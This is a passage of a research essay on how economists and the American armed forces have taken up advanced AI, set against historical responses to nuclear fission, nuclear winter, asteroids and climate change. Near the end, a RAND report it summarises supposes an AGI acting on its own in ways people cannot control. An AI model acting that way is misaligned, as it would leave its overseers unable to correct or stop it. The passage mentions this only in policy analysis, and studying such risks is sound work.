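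The chart attracted attention because a central bank had drawn a line for human extinction. It counts as a mention on the steps of engagement, since Wynne and Derr did not estimate the chance of extinction or ask what might lower it. Other reserve banks have gone further with the economics. The San Francisco Fed invited Korinek (2025) to speak about transformative AI that April, and the Chicago Fed, where Karger works, published the survey by Karger and colleagues as a working paper. Individual economists did this work, and none of it amounts to a central bank's position. The survey paper carries the usual disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect the views of the Federal Reserve.

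### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026 Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and Cunningham released a joint statement called "We Must Act Now". The first three had organised the Stanford conference. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) printed the whole text, which makes three points:

1. AI may become "radically more powerful" over the next ten years.
2. This could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It could bring risks, including large-scale job losses, and opportunities such as much higher living standards.
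3. Economists, policymakers and the heads of technology companies need to start work at once. They should study what transformative AI would do to the economy, and create "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer it towards complementing people and benefiting society.

The only risk named in the statement is job loss. It does not mention losing control of AI, extinction, weapons or deliberate misuse. The word "including" leaves room for other dangers, and "guardrails" could cover safety rules, but a reader unfamiliar with loss of control would not learn about it from the statement. It also contains no proposal for a particular law, budget or limit on AI development.

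The organisers probably omitted these risks because they wanted as many signatures as possible. They knew of the risks, as three of the four had put safety risks among their nine Grand Challenges, and their own volume ended with Jones's chapter on extinction. Axios attributed the broad agreement to a "tight and vague" text, and economists who disagree about extinction can all agree that jobs are an economist's business. The lawyers and the Vatican also concentrated on the parts of the problem that were already within their jurisdiction.

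More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed the statement when it came out. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* named Acemoglu, Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke among them. Forbes (2026) soon counted close to 1,800 signatures, and by 15 July Axios reported a total approaching 2,000. A ninefold rise in two days looks like the cascade in Granovetter's model, in which each name makes it safer to add the next. But heavy press coverage would have had the same effect by reaching people who had never been afraid to sign but hadn't heard of the statement.

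Acemoglu's signature shows that a name on the list reveals little about the signer's forecast. In 2024 he expected AI to add 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity. Axios quoted a post in which he called companies' pursuit of AGI an agenda for displacing people from meaningful work and said that steering AI must therefore be a priority. He could sign because the text says only that AI "may" become far more powerful. Someone who expects AGI in three years and someone who thinks it is the wrong goal could both accept every sentence.

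John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected to the call for action. He asked how policymakers could act "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad that nobody had tried to steer the steam engine. His complaint is reasonable, since the statement calls for urgent action without naming a policy. It is a weaker objection to the statement's first request, which is to understand the economics, because policymakers who don't know what to do have good reason to study the subject.

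The organisers' connections with AI companies are another reason for caution. Korinek was on leave at Anthropic, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's press release. CMS named Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt among the signatories, and an Associated Press report in Newsday mentioned executives from Google and OpenAI. These companies benefit when prominent economists describe their product as bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and they may prefer a warning about jobs to one about losing control. But Korinek's interest in the subject predates Anthropic. He wrote in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, his research summary for the NBER, that he had studied it for nearly a decade.

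The statement also came before economists had settled what AI was doing to jobs. In 2025 Brynjolfsson and two colleagues found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was not linked to whether firms had adopted AI. Platformer reported that in a *Wall Street Journal* survey of 16 leading economists, a month before the statement, half expected AI to cause no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains. In Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, Jason Furman, who signed the statement, judges AI's overall effect on employment so far to be "small to zero".

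Many economists signed while the data were still unclear, so missing data cannot have been the only thing holding them back. They were responding mostly to what AI systems could do and to what the companies said would come next. An article quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2026) in May had described most economists as seeing little sign of disruption yet but starting to take the possibility seriously.

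Whether the statement was the profession's own position is debatable. UVA Darden (2026), the business school where Korinek teaches, noted that it reflects the views of individual signatories in an unsettled debate. The same was true of the economists' climate statements of 1997 and 2019, which thousands signed. If those count as the profession's position, economists had reached the third step on AI's importance by July 2026. They have issued no comparable statement on the danger that AI might escape human control.

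### Money, staff and action

Technology companies and foundations already interested in AI have provided much of the money for this work. Microsoft and the Sloan Foundation support the NBER programme behind the Stanford conference. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which has long funded work on AI risk, paid for the survey by Karger and colleagues. Aaron Chatterji of Duke University also worked at OpenAI when he and two colleagues wrote their conference chapter, *Transformative AI and Firms* (2025).

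Anthropic now has its own research institute, which publishes papers by economists. In September 2026 it published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Korinek, Charles Jones and three others, which models the economy to 2030 under modest, substantial and extreme change. In the modest case, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 and raises unemployment by a tenth of a point. A company interested only in hype probably would not have published that figure. Still, economists who get their salary or data from an AI company have a reason to be tactful about whether it should slow down, and few people in this small field have no such connection.

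Universities have started training people who might be more independent. Trammell teaches a course at Stanford, also called *The Economics of Transformative AI*, with two sessions on existential risk and growth and another on AI governance. These commitments are small compared with the jobs that governments and universities created for climate economists, but a doctoral student can now learn the subject from somebody who works on it.

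Economists have done least on the fifth step, acting to reduce the danger. On climate change, they had given governments a tool, the tradable pollution permit, long before most of the profession was interested. The nearest equivalent for AI borrows that tool but came from AI forecasters. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* describes their proposal, an international cap-and-trade system for computing power. Governments would verify a slowdown in AI development and keep AI from improving itself, while companies continued to use it in less risky areas.

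## How armed forces took up nuclear weapons, nuclear winter, asteroids and climate change

The person who answered Fischer in 2022 expected the military to speak up about AI because it sometimes recognises and responds to emerging dangers. The American armed forces' record on nuclear fission, nuclear winter, asteroids and climate change shows when they responded and what they wanted at the time.

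### Theories of military change

Political scientists have mostly studied how armed forces adopt new ways of fighting. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Barry Posen argued that armed forces rarely change on their own, so civilian leaders who fear a war have to make them. According to Small Wars Journal, civilians lack military expertise, so they work through a maverick, an officer who already agrees that change is necessary. If Posen is right, officers will take up a new danger only after a president or a legislature pushes them to.

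Stephen Rosen argued in *Winning the Next War* (1991) that change comes from inside the services. Senior officers develop a new idea of how to win, then make sure young officers who specialise in it can reach high rank. The US Navy did this for its pilots between the world wars. On this view, change in peacetime takes about as long as an officer's career, and a danger will not get lasting attention unless officers can reach high rank by working on it.

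Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that to copy a proven military innovation, a country needs enough money to buy or build the technology and the ability to change how its armed forces recruit, train and operate. These conditions are more useful for predicting which countries will respond than when they will do so.

All of these theories are about winning wars, and none was designed for a danger without an enemy, such as an asteroid. Specialists have also largely rejected the simpler idea that fear of a rival's weapons is enough to make armed forces change.

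### Nuclear fission, 1939–42

German chemists split uranium nuclei in December 1938. Each split, or fission, releases energy and a few neutrons, which can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. A controlled reaction would supply heat for an engine, and an uncontrolled one might explode.

On 17 March 1939 Enrico Fermi described these possibilities to representatives of the Navy and the Army in Washington. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's first public account of the bomb project, wrote that the Navy only asked Fermi to keep it informed. The Department of Energy's *Enrico Fermi* calls the briefing largely unsuccessful. But Ahern (2003), an archivist who went through the Navy's papers, found that it quickly led to some funding. Ross Gunn, a physicist at the Naval Research Laboratory, attended the briefing, and three days later he and the laboratory's director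 asked an admiral for $1,500 to start research on uranium. They had the money by the end of the meeting.

Gunn wanted an engine for submarines. Diesel engines need oxygen, which limited how far and fast submarines could travel underwater, but a nuclear reactor would need none. Gunn knew that whoever solved the power problem could build a bomb with little extra work, but he hoped the United States would never have reason to use one.

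The Army showed less interest. In August 1939 Albert Einstein, with the help of the physicist Leo Szilard, wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt to warn him that Germany might be working on a uranium bomb. Alexander Sachs, a Wall Street economist, explained the letter to Roosevelt in October, and Roosevelt set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, the head of the National Bureau of Standards. At the committee's meeting, the Army's representative, Colonel Keith Adamson, scoffed at Szilard, according to Sihra's *Keith Adamson*. The physicist Edward Teller, who attended, recalled the Army's representative saying that moral conviction wins wars, not weapons. In one account, another physicist replied that in that case Congress could perhaps cut the Army's budget, and Adamson snapped that the physicists would get their money.

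They got $6,000 in February 1940 and had spent only about half of it by November. Smyth counted sixteen approved projects by November 1941, worth about $300,000 in total. At the time, a single radar laboratory had a budget of several million dollars.

By then civilians were running the work. In June 1940 Roosevelt had put it under a new research committee led by the engineer Vannevar Bush, and the committee removed the military members (Gosling, 2010, *The Manhattan Project*). Bush wanted to know whether uranium could help win the coming war, but two scientific reviews in 1941 disappointed him. The first gave 1945 as the earliest likely date for a bomb, and the second offered no prospect of immediate uses.

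A British study changed Bush's mind. In July 1941 he received a draft from the MAUD Committee, a group of scientists whom the British government had asked whether a bomb was possible. They estimated that a bomb with ten kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily, would cause an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry it, and that it could be ready in about two years. Bush took the findings to Roosevelt on 9 October. In November an American panel broadly confirmed them and estimated that separating enough uranium-235 would cost between $50 million and $100 million.

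Roosevelt gave his approval in January 1942, six weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. By spring the scientists had "plenty of money, but too little time", according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. On 13 August the Army created the Manhattan Engineer District, which gave the Manhattan Project its name. The project eventually cost about $2 billion.

The large military programme began almost three and a half years after Fermi's briefing, but only 13 months after the MAUD draft. Fear of Germany had been Einstein's main argument in 1939, and for two years it had brought in only small sums. Money became plentiful once respected scientists had explained how to build a bomb in time for the war and the United States was fighting in it. The fear was also exaggerated. Gosling notes that German scientists were little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than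 at the beginning.

Much of this fits Posen's theory, because civilians decided to build the bomb and then brought in the Army. They needed its Corps of Engineers for construction and security, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The colonel who set up the new district, like most other Army officers, knew nothing about nuclear physics, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Begins* (2014).

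Gunn was the maverick, but the Navy gained little from his early start. Bush had quarrelled with the admiral who first paid for Gunn's research, and advised Roosevelt to keep the Navy out of the project. Ahern plainly sympathises with Gunn, but the case still shows that an officer or scientist can recognise a technology early and have little influence over it.

Horowitz's theory helps explain why only one country succeeded. Britain had the best plan in 1941 but could not afford a full programme while fighting for its survival. Japan's effort suffered from wartime shortages, and Germany's government never settled on a coherent strategy. All three countries had dangerous rivals and the prospect of the same weapon, so these alone were not enough for success.

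### Nuclear winter, 1983–85

Forty years later, scientists warned the Pentagon of a danger that its own weapons would create. Weinberger (1985), in *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, traced the idea to research on asteroids. In 1980 scientists proposed that dust from an asteroid impact had cooled the planet and wiped out more than half of all species. The National Academy of Sciences then asked whether dust from nuclear explosions might have a similar effect, and at a meeting in April 1982 it learned that smoke might matter even more.

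In December 1983 Carl Sagan and four colleagues published the paper that made "nuclear winter" famous. Nuclear explosions would set cities and forests on fire, and the smoke would rise, spread around the hemisphere and absorb sunlight before it reached the ground. In their calculations, the interiors of continents would be nearly dark and below freezing for up to several months.

Government scientists had already reached similar conclusions. In August 1983 a team at Lawrence Livermore, a laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons, studied a war with about 6,300 warheads. Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024) reports that the team found sunlight at the surface of the Northern Hemisphere could fall by 90% or more and continental land could cool by up to 30°C. Teller, who had founded the laboratory, was surprised by Sagan's findings and looked for ways to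 refute them, but he conceded that nobody could rule out a nuclear winter.

The Pentagon was also quick to pay for research. It spent $400,000 in the fiscal year that ended in September 1983, before Sagan's paper appeared, and it funded a full study by the National Academy. By February 1984, the Defense Nuclear Agency was giving briefings about "atmospheric trauma", according to the National Security Archive (2022). So the military began studying nuclear winter about as quickly as the Navy had begun studying fission, and with far more money.

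Congress ordered the Defense Secretary, Caspar Weinberger, to report by March 1985 on what the Pentagon would do about nuclear winter. Weinberger accepted that the basic mechanism was plausible but argued that nobody could predict how severe the cooling would be. Some of his criticisms were strong. Sagan's model treated the hemisphere as a single column of air, so it could not include the oceans, whose stored heat would soften the cooling. A study of 3,500 hypothetical targets outside cities had also found less smoke than Sagan's team assumed, by a factor of more than 30 in July and almost 300 in January. But the study left out burning cities, which were the main worry.

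Weinberger argued that the United States must prevent nuclear war, whatever its effect on the climate, by deterring the Soviet Union. In his view, the government's existing plans for new weapons, missile defence and arms control all supported deterrence, so they remained "fundamentally sound". He acknowledged that officials had reached the same conclusion each time scientists discovered another global effect of nuclear war.

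This argument hardly depends on the science, because a Pentagon concerned only with preventing war would keep the same policy whether a war would cool the planet by one degree or by thirty. But deterrence might fail, and then the number of burning cities would matter a great deal. Halving the number of people a war would kill saves as many lives on average as halving the chance of war, unless it also makes war more likely. Weinberger's best reply was that less fearsome forces could make war more likely by tempting the Soviet Union to attack. He also rejected the hope that nuclear winter would deter Soviet leaders by itself, since nobody knew whether they believed in it.

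The one improvement he could point to was a smaller American stockpile. Over about twenty years its total explosive power had fallen to nearly a quarter of its earlier level, and the number of weapons had fallen by about 30%. The services had wanted more accurate weapons, which can destroy the same targets with smaller explosions. The change would probably make a nuclear winter less severe, but nobody had made it for that reason.

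Consultants gave the Pentagon different advice the same summer. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*, they found that American planners did not consider how much smoke and dust attacking a given target would produce. They suggested that smaller missiles with single warheads might be more useful than the new MX missile, which carried ten. They also warned that nuclear winter could make a surprise attack on the enemy's leaders more attractive, because such an attack would take fewer warheads than one on missile silos.

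The war plans do not seem to have changed. *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter* reports that the Pentagon had not adopted such proposals, still wanted large warheads like the MX's, and still planned to attack cities. Weinberger had insisted that American strategy did not target civilians. Both statements could be true if planners aimed at factories and command posts in cities, but those attacks would produce much the same smoke as attacks aimed at the cities themselves.

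Planners may have ignored smoke mainly out of habit. Lynn Eden's *Whole World on Fire* (2004) examined why American war planners had long calculated the damage from blast but had never systematically included firestorms. In an article posted by the National Security Archive, she gives a very conservative estimate that fire doubles the damage from modern nuclear weapons. A wish to hide bad news is therefore a poor explanation for the omission, since counting fire would have made their weapons look far more destructive. Leaving it out could still have suited the services, because they would have needed fewer warheads if they had counted it. Either way, planners had no method for predicting fire in the 1950s, and that became a reason to leave it out.

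Research on nuclear winter continued on a small scale. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reported that federal agencies spent a total of about $3.5 million on it in fiscal 1985 and planned to spend $5.5 million in 1986. The 1985 spending was equal to about 0.0014% of the defence budget, which was roughly $250 billion.

Some scientists think the warning had a larger effect on political leaders. Physics Today's *Environmental consequences of nuclear war*, written by researchers in the field, says that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev recognised the environmental danger and negotiated treaties to reduce their arsenals, which peaked in 1986. Having fewer weapons does reduce the smoke a war could produce, but both leaders had many other reasons to cut, and politicians, not officers, made the decision.

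The Pentagon's assessments still cover only the "prompt military effects" of nuclear weapons, such as blast and local fallout, according to the Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* Congress had to order another study of the wider effects, which an agency of the Energy Department paid for. The National Academies published it as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* in 2025, forty years after Weinberger's report.

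### Asteroids

The impact hypothesis that led scientists to the idea of nuclear winter also raised the question of whether another asteroid might hit the Earth. NASA held a workshop on the danger in 1981, but little came of it. Astronomers who studied the danger complained of a "giggle factor", because politicians and journalists found it hard to discuss asteroid impacts without laughing.

In 1990, a year after an asteroid a few hundred metres wide passed close to the Earth, Congress asked NASA to study how to find such objects and how to stop them. The group that studied detection published its Spaceguard report in 1992. It proposed building six new telescopes for about $50 million, which would find almost all the asteroids more than a kilometre wide within 25 years. An asteroid that size could ruin harvests around the world if it hit the Earth.

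The group that studied interception met at Los Alamos, another nuclear weapons laboratory. The Cold War had just ended, and weapons designers proposed using nuclear explosives to destroy or deflect asteroids. Critics suspected them of looking for a new enemy. Carl Sagan and the astronomer Steven Ostro later raised a more serious objection, that a country able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Since large impacts are extremely rare, they thought this misuse could be the greater danger.

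Shoemaker–Levy 9, a comet that had broken into more than twenty pieces, hit Jupiter in July 1994 and left dark marks, some as wide as the Earth. Astronomers had predicted the collision, so people could watch it happen, and the idea of an impact on Earth became much harder to laugh at. The same month, a committee of the House of Representatives asked NASA to work with the Defense Department on a plan to find large asteroids. In 1998 NASA set a goal of finding 90% of those over a kilometre wide within ten years.

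The Air Force had equipment that could find asteroids because it needed to track satellites. Satellites and asteroids both look like faint dots moving against the stars, so a telescope that can find one can find the other. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory began using an Air Force telescope in Hawaii to look for asteroids in 1995. In New Mexico, a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) adapted the Air Force's satellite-tracking technology for another search, which the Air Force and NASA both funded. That search found more near-Earth asteroids than any other for several years after 1998.

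This is probably the military's most useful contribution to reducing a natural existential-scale risk, and it required very little sacrifice. The Air Force did not have to give up a weapon or change a plan, and its researchers got to test their detectors on the night sky. The same was true of Clementine, a space probe that the Pentagon's missile defence organisation launched in January 1994. It was supposed to test missile defence sensors by flying past an asteroid, but it malfunctioned after mapping the Moon.

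A few officers did want to do more. Simon Worden, an Air Force general and astronomer who had worked on Clementine, warned in 2002 that India and Pakistan could mistake an exploding meteor for a nuclear attack. Worden is close to Posen's idea of a maverick, but the civilian leadership gave the job to NASA instead of pushing the Air Force to do it. NASA met its detection goal a little late, in about 2010, and in 2022 it deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed the asteroid's orbit.

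### Climate change

The US Navy paid for some of the basic research on carbon dioxide in the 1950s, before economists had shown any interest in it. The Navy needed to understand the oceans and the atmosphere to operate in them. Concern about the danger to the Navy itself came later. *Global Climate Change Implications for the United States Navy*, written by Terry Kelley at the Naval War College in 1990, examined what rising seas and different weather would mean for naval bases and operations. Congress created a defence environmental research programme the same year, partly so that climate scientists could use military data.

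Some of those data were extremely valuable for documenting climate change. Navy submarines had been measuring the thickness of Arctic ice since the 1950s, because they needed to know where they could surface as they prepared for a possible war with the Soviet Union. When scientists compared the old records with new ones in 1999, they found that the ice had thinned by about 40%.

The Pentagon was less helpful in limiting its own emissions. During the 1997 negotiations on the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty to set limits on greenhouse gases, American officials won exemptions for fuel used in international transport and in multinational military operations. Neta Crawford, a political scientist, later estimated that the Defense Department emitted about 59 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2017. That was under 1% of the American total, but probably more than any other institution in the world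 emitted.

Retired officers changed how the military discussed climate change. In 2007 eleven former generals and admirals wrote *National Security and the Threat of Climate Change* for CNA, a research organisation that works for the Navy. They called climate change a "threat multiplier", meaning that droughts, floods and food shortages would make unstable countries more violent. One of them, the former Army chief of staff Gordon Sullivan, argued that a commander who waits for complete certainty will lose the battle. In 1985 Weinberger had used uncertainty about nuclear winter as a reason to leave policy alone. But Sullivan was asking officers to prepare for storms and wars, which they do anyway, while nuclear winter might have required them to give up targets.

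Like tenured economists, retired officers could speak freely, because they were not waiting for promotion. Congress soon required the Pentagon to consider climate change in its main planning review, and the Pentagon did so in the 2010 edition. The Navy had already set up a climate task force under its chief oceanographer in 2009.

Serving officers tended to define the danger of climate change narrowly. They wanted bases that did not flood and forces that used less fuel, because insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan were attacking the convoys that delivered it. They also wanted to operate in the Arctic, where melting ice was opening routes that Russia could use. Most of this is adaptation. Burning less fuel also reduces emissions, but only as a side effect.

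The effort grew and shrank with each change of president. Donald Trump's national security strategy of 2017 no longer listed climate change as a threat, and the Navy closed its task force in 2019. But a Republican-controlled Congress had asked for a list of vulnerable bases, and in 2019 the Pentagon reported that 53 of the 79 it examined already had recurrent flooding. Joe Biden's administration then made climate change a priority and asked for about $3.1 billion for it in the 2023 defence budget, 0.4% of the total. In March 2025 Pete Hegseth, Trump's new Defense Secretary, said the department "does not do climate change crap".

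Posen's theory fits these reversals well, since civilians both started and stopped the effort. Rosen's theory helps explain why the effort was so easy to stop. One of the Navy's oceanographers became an admiral and led the task force, but officers reach the top by commanding ships, aircraft and troops. After more than thirty years of studies, few senior people had built their careers on climate change, so few had a reason to defend the work when the orders changed.

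### Weapons and hazards

People often suppose that armed forces respond quickly to a danger when it offers a weapon, or when a rival may get that weapon first, and slowly when the danger threatens everyone. The table compares the four cases.

| Danger | First contact | First money | Large military programme | What the military wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | March 1939 | March 1939 ($1,500) | August 1942 | A submarine engine, later a bomb |
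| Nuclear winter | 1982–83 | Fiscal 1983 ($400,000) | None | To keep its weapons and war plans |
| Asteroids | By 1992 | By 1994 (Clementine) | None | Better sensors and satellite tracking |
| Climate change | 1990 (first Navy study) | Early 1990s | 2021–25, then cancelled | Usable bases, less fuel, Arctic access |

The pattern holds for large programmes but not for earlier steps such as supporting research. Fission was the only one of these dangers that offered a decisive weapon, and the only one on which the military spent billions within a few years. But the Pentagon paid for research on nuclear winter almost as soon as it heard of the idea, while the Army's representative had to be embarrassed into supporting research on the bomb. Armed forces seem willing to study almost anything, so a study is weak evidence that they will act.

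The armed forces also demanded less evidence for nuclear weapons than for nuclear winter. The Army created the Manhattan Engineer District in 1942, four months before Fermi produced the first chain reaction. Coming second seemed unbearable, so the government spent heavily on a weapon that might not work. With nuclear winter, officials treated the same kind of uncertainty as a reason to wait. The country was at war in 1942 and not in 1985, which is a real difference, but even in 1985 the Pentagon bought new missiles without waiting for certainty about Soviet intentions.

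What each remedy required of the military explains its response to these hazards better than a simple lack of interest does. The military helped most when it could use what it already had, such as telescopes built to track satellites or sonar records from submarines, and least when the remedy would have interfered with its main job. The Air Force provided telescopes for asteroid searches, but war plans did not account for the smoke that could cause a nuclear winter. Climate change fell in between, because the services protected their bases but resisted limits on how much fuel they burned in operations. On this view, the military's response depends less on whether a danger threatens everyone than on whether reducing it would weaken the armed forces against a rival.

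If AI follows the same pattern, armed forces will spend heavily on it as a weapon and pay for some studies of its dangers. They will accept safety measures that also make their systems more useful, and resist those that might let a rival get ahead.

Four cases can't prove this. All of them come from one country, and the nuclear winter case grew out of the asteroid case. The world war also explains much of the bomb project's speed. Two of the hazards were slow or unlikely, and officers might have responded faster to an imminent one.

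### Exceptions

Armed forces have sometimes made their own weapons safer, which seems to contradict the pattern. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons stationed in Europe. Members of Congress had toured the bases there and found some bombs guarded by a single American soldier. The locks prevented a thief, a mutinous officer or an allied government from using a weapon without the code.

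Many officers disliked the locks. A nuclear weapon should always work when a president orders its use and never work otherwise, but any safeguard against unauthorised use makes it slightly less certain that the weapon will work when ordered. Kennedy and the laboratories wanted more protection against unauthorised use than the services did, so this case supports Posen's theory about civilian pressure. Adding the locks was also politically easier than changing war plans, since the United States kept all its weapons.

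Armed forces responded more quickly to accidents. In January 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed in Greenland and contaminated the ice with plutonium. The Air Force stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air almost immediately. Two years earlier, four bombs had fallen on or near a village after a collision over Spain, but the flights had continued on a smaller scale. By 1968 the United States needed the flights much less because it also had long-range missiles ready to launch.

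The same year, the Pentagon required that an accident have less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a nuclear explosion. Some older weapons did not meet this standard. From the 1970s Robert Peurifoy, an engineer at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, urged the government to replace or modify them. But the armed services preferred to spend the money on new weapons, and the Air Force kept loading one missile that worried him onto alert bombers until 1990. Reducing the danger took more than 15 years, even though it was mainly a danger to Americans and the engineers knew how to reduce it.

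The American decision to give up biological weapons is harder to reconcile with the idea that armed forces always want any weapon a rival might have. On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced these weapons and ordered the American stockpile destroyed, even though the country had spent more than 25 years developing them and the Soviet Union had not promised to give them up too.

Civilians made the decision, however. Nixon's Defense Secretary, Melvin Laird, had asked for a review, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the ability to retaliate with biological weapons. The weapons were also of doubtful use, because they act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own troops, and because the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Scientists such as the biologist Matthew Meselson added that American research would show poorer countries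 how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction, so the United States would be safer if nobody developed them. That reasoning helped produce a 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which the Soviet Union signed and then secretly violated on a huge scale.

The clearest exception, though much less famous, is the American military's move away from chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In the 1980s it was a large user of two kinds, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and halons. It used halons to put out fires in tanks and aircraft, and its technical standards led manufacturers to clean electronic circuit boards with CFCs. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to reduce production of these chemicals. The Pentagon told the services to cut their use in 1989, and worked with the Environmental Protection Agency and companies to test other ways of cleaning circuit boards. The military was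 contributing to a global danger and had no weapon to gain by reducing it. But once the tests succeeded, the services could have the same electronics, cleaned with a different solvent.

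## How armed forces took up advanced AI

The American armed forces have paid for AI research almost since the field began. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much thinking of military importance on their own before 1980. He wanted to use the time until then to build computers that could work as people's partners. In 1962 he took charge of computing research at ARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency (now DARPA), which became a main sponsor of the AI laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon.

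The Air Force group had estimated when machines would think for themselves, but the Pentagon mostly funded tools for specific tasks. In 1969 Congress stopped it from funding research that had no direct link to a military function. Between 1983 and 1993 DARPA spent about $1 billion on a programme whose goals included a driverless vehicle for the Army, an assistant for fighter pilots and a battle-planning system for the Navy. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to spot objects in drone video. Officers could judge each project by whether it performed its task, and had no reason to ask what would happen if a machine could do every job.

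### Three studies

The Pentagon once asked JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the government on technical questions, about AGI. JASON finished its report, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence Relevant to DoD*, in January 2017. The group reported that to most computer scientists, claims of an existential threat from AI seemed "at best uninformed". They considered AGI a small field that attracted far more attention than its results deserved, and advised the Pentagon to spend modestly on it and put serious money into AI that helps people do their work.

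This was a fair summary of what most AI researchers were saying in public, but it was soon out of date. Five months later, researchers at Google published the design on which nearly all of today's language models are based. JASON's scientists also warned that engineers had no good way to verify how a neural network would behave. They treated this as an obstacle to using AI in weapons, but it is also one of the main reasons people worry about losing control of AI.

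In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, was vice-chair. Its final report, published in March 2021, had more than 700 pages but contained little about AGI. The commissioners warned that the United States was not prepared to compete in the age of AI. They wanted the armed forces to be ready to use AI throughout their work by 2025, and the Pentagon to spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research. They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons but urged the government to confirm that only people could authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

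In March 2025 Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which argued that a country close to building superintelligence would provoke its rivals into sabotaging the project.

A month earlier Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, had published *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. They considered AGI plausible enough for strategists to take seriously, and listed five things it might do:

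- give one country a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that disables an enemy's defences
- shift economic and military power between countries
- help people without expertise to build weapons of mass destruction
- act on its own in ways that people cannot control
- make the world less stable, even if nobody succeeds in building it

Mitre and Predd pointed out that solving one of these problems can make another worse. A country that races to get the weapon first has less time to make sure it can control the system, and may frighten a rival into attacking. They also contrasted AGI with nuclear fission, because physicists in 1939 could explain how a chain reaction might lead to a bomb, while nobody can yet describe a sure route to AGI.

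The advice went from "uninformed" to "plausible" in eight years. This doesn't show that officers had changed their minds, because the advice came from different people, and Mitre and Predd were not speaking for the Pentagon.

### The committee that Congress ordered

The first legal duty to plan for AGI began as a U.S. Senate bill. On 31 July 2025, Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, introduced *S. 2604* (2025) to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in the Pentagon. The bill defined AGI as systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence at most cognitive tasks. Congress put a revised version into its annual defence policy act, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which became law on 18 December. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the final text.

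Congress changed the name to the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee and dropped Rounds's definition of AGI, although the term still appears throughout. In *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, DefenseScoop used a definition from IBM, under which AGI must match people at any task. AGI in IBM's sense could arrive decades later than AGI in Rounds's sense, so the committee could push back the expected date by choosing a stricter definition.

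Congress strengthened the bill in other ways. Rounds had asked for a strategy for adopting AGI, with ethical guardrails. The law also calls for a policy on reducing the risks of systems more advanced than any that exist, and for an assessment of whether people will be able to override AI. The committee must forecast how AGI might be built, assess what America's adversaries are doing to get it, and develop ways to defend against them.

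The deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee. Congress named thirteen officials as members, seven of them serving officers, including the second-in-command of each armed service. The members, who also include the official in charge of the Pentagon's budget, have enough authority to change what the Pentagon buys. Congress required the defense secretary to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. It must meet at least once every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, with an unclassified version for the public. It will dissolve at the end of 2027.

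The committee may never have met. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June that the Pentagon had set it up, and none has appeared since. The Pentagon does not have to announce a meeting, so this silence is weak evidence that the committee has not met. Still, six weeks after the deadline, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief and by law a member of the committee, described his office's work to a House subcommittee. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), he mentioned neither the committee nor AGI.

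Congress also gave the committee no staff or money of its own. Basumallik and colleagues expect its busy members to be tempted to send subordinates, who could write a report that satisfies Congress but puts off the hard disagreements. They note that the committee could still succeed, since the Pentagon has used similar ones to speed up its work on software and autonomous systems. But if it started on time and met only as often as the law requires, it would have just three or four meetings before its report was due.

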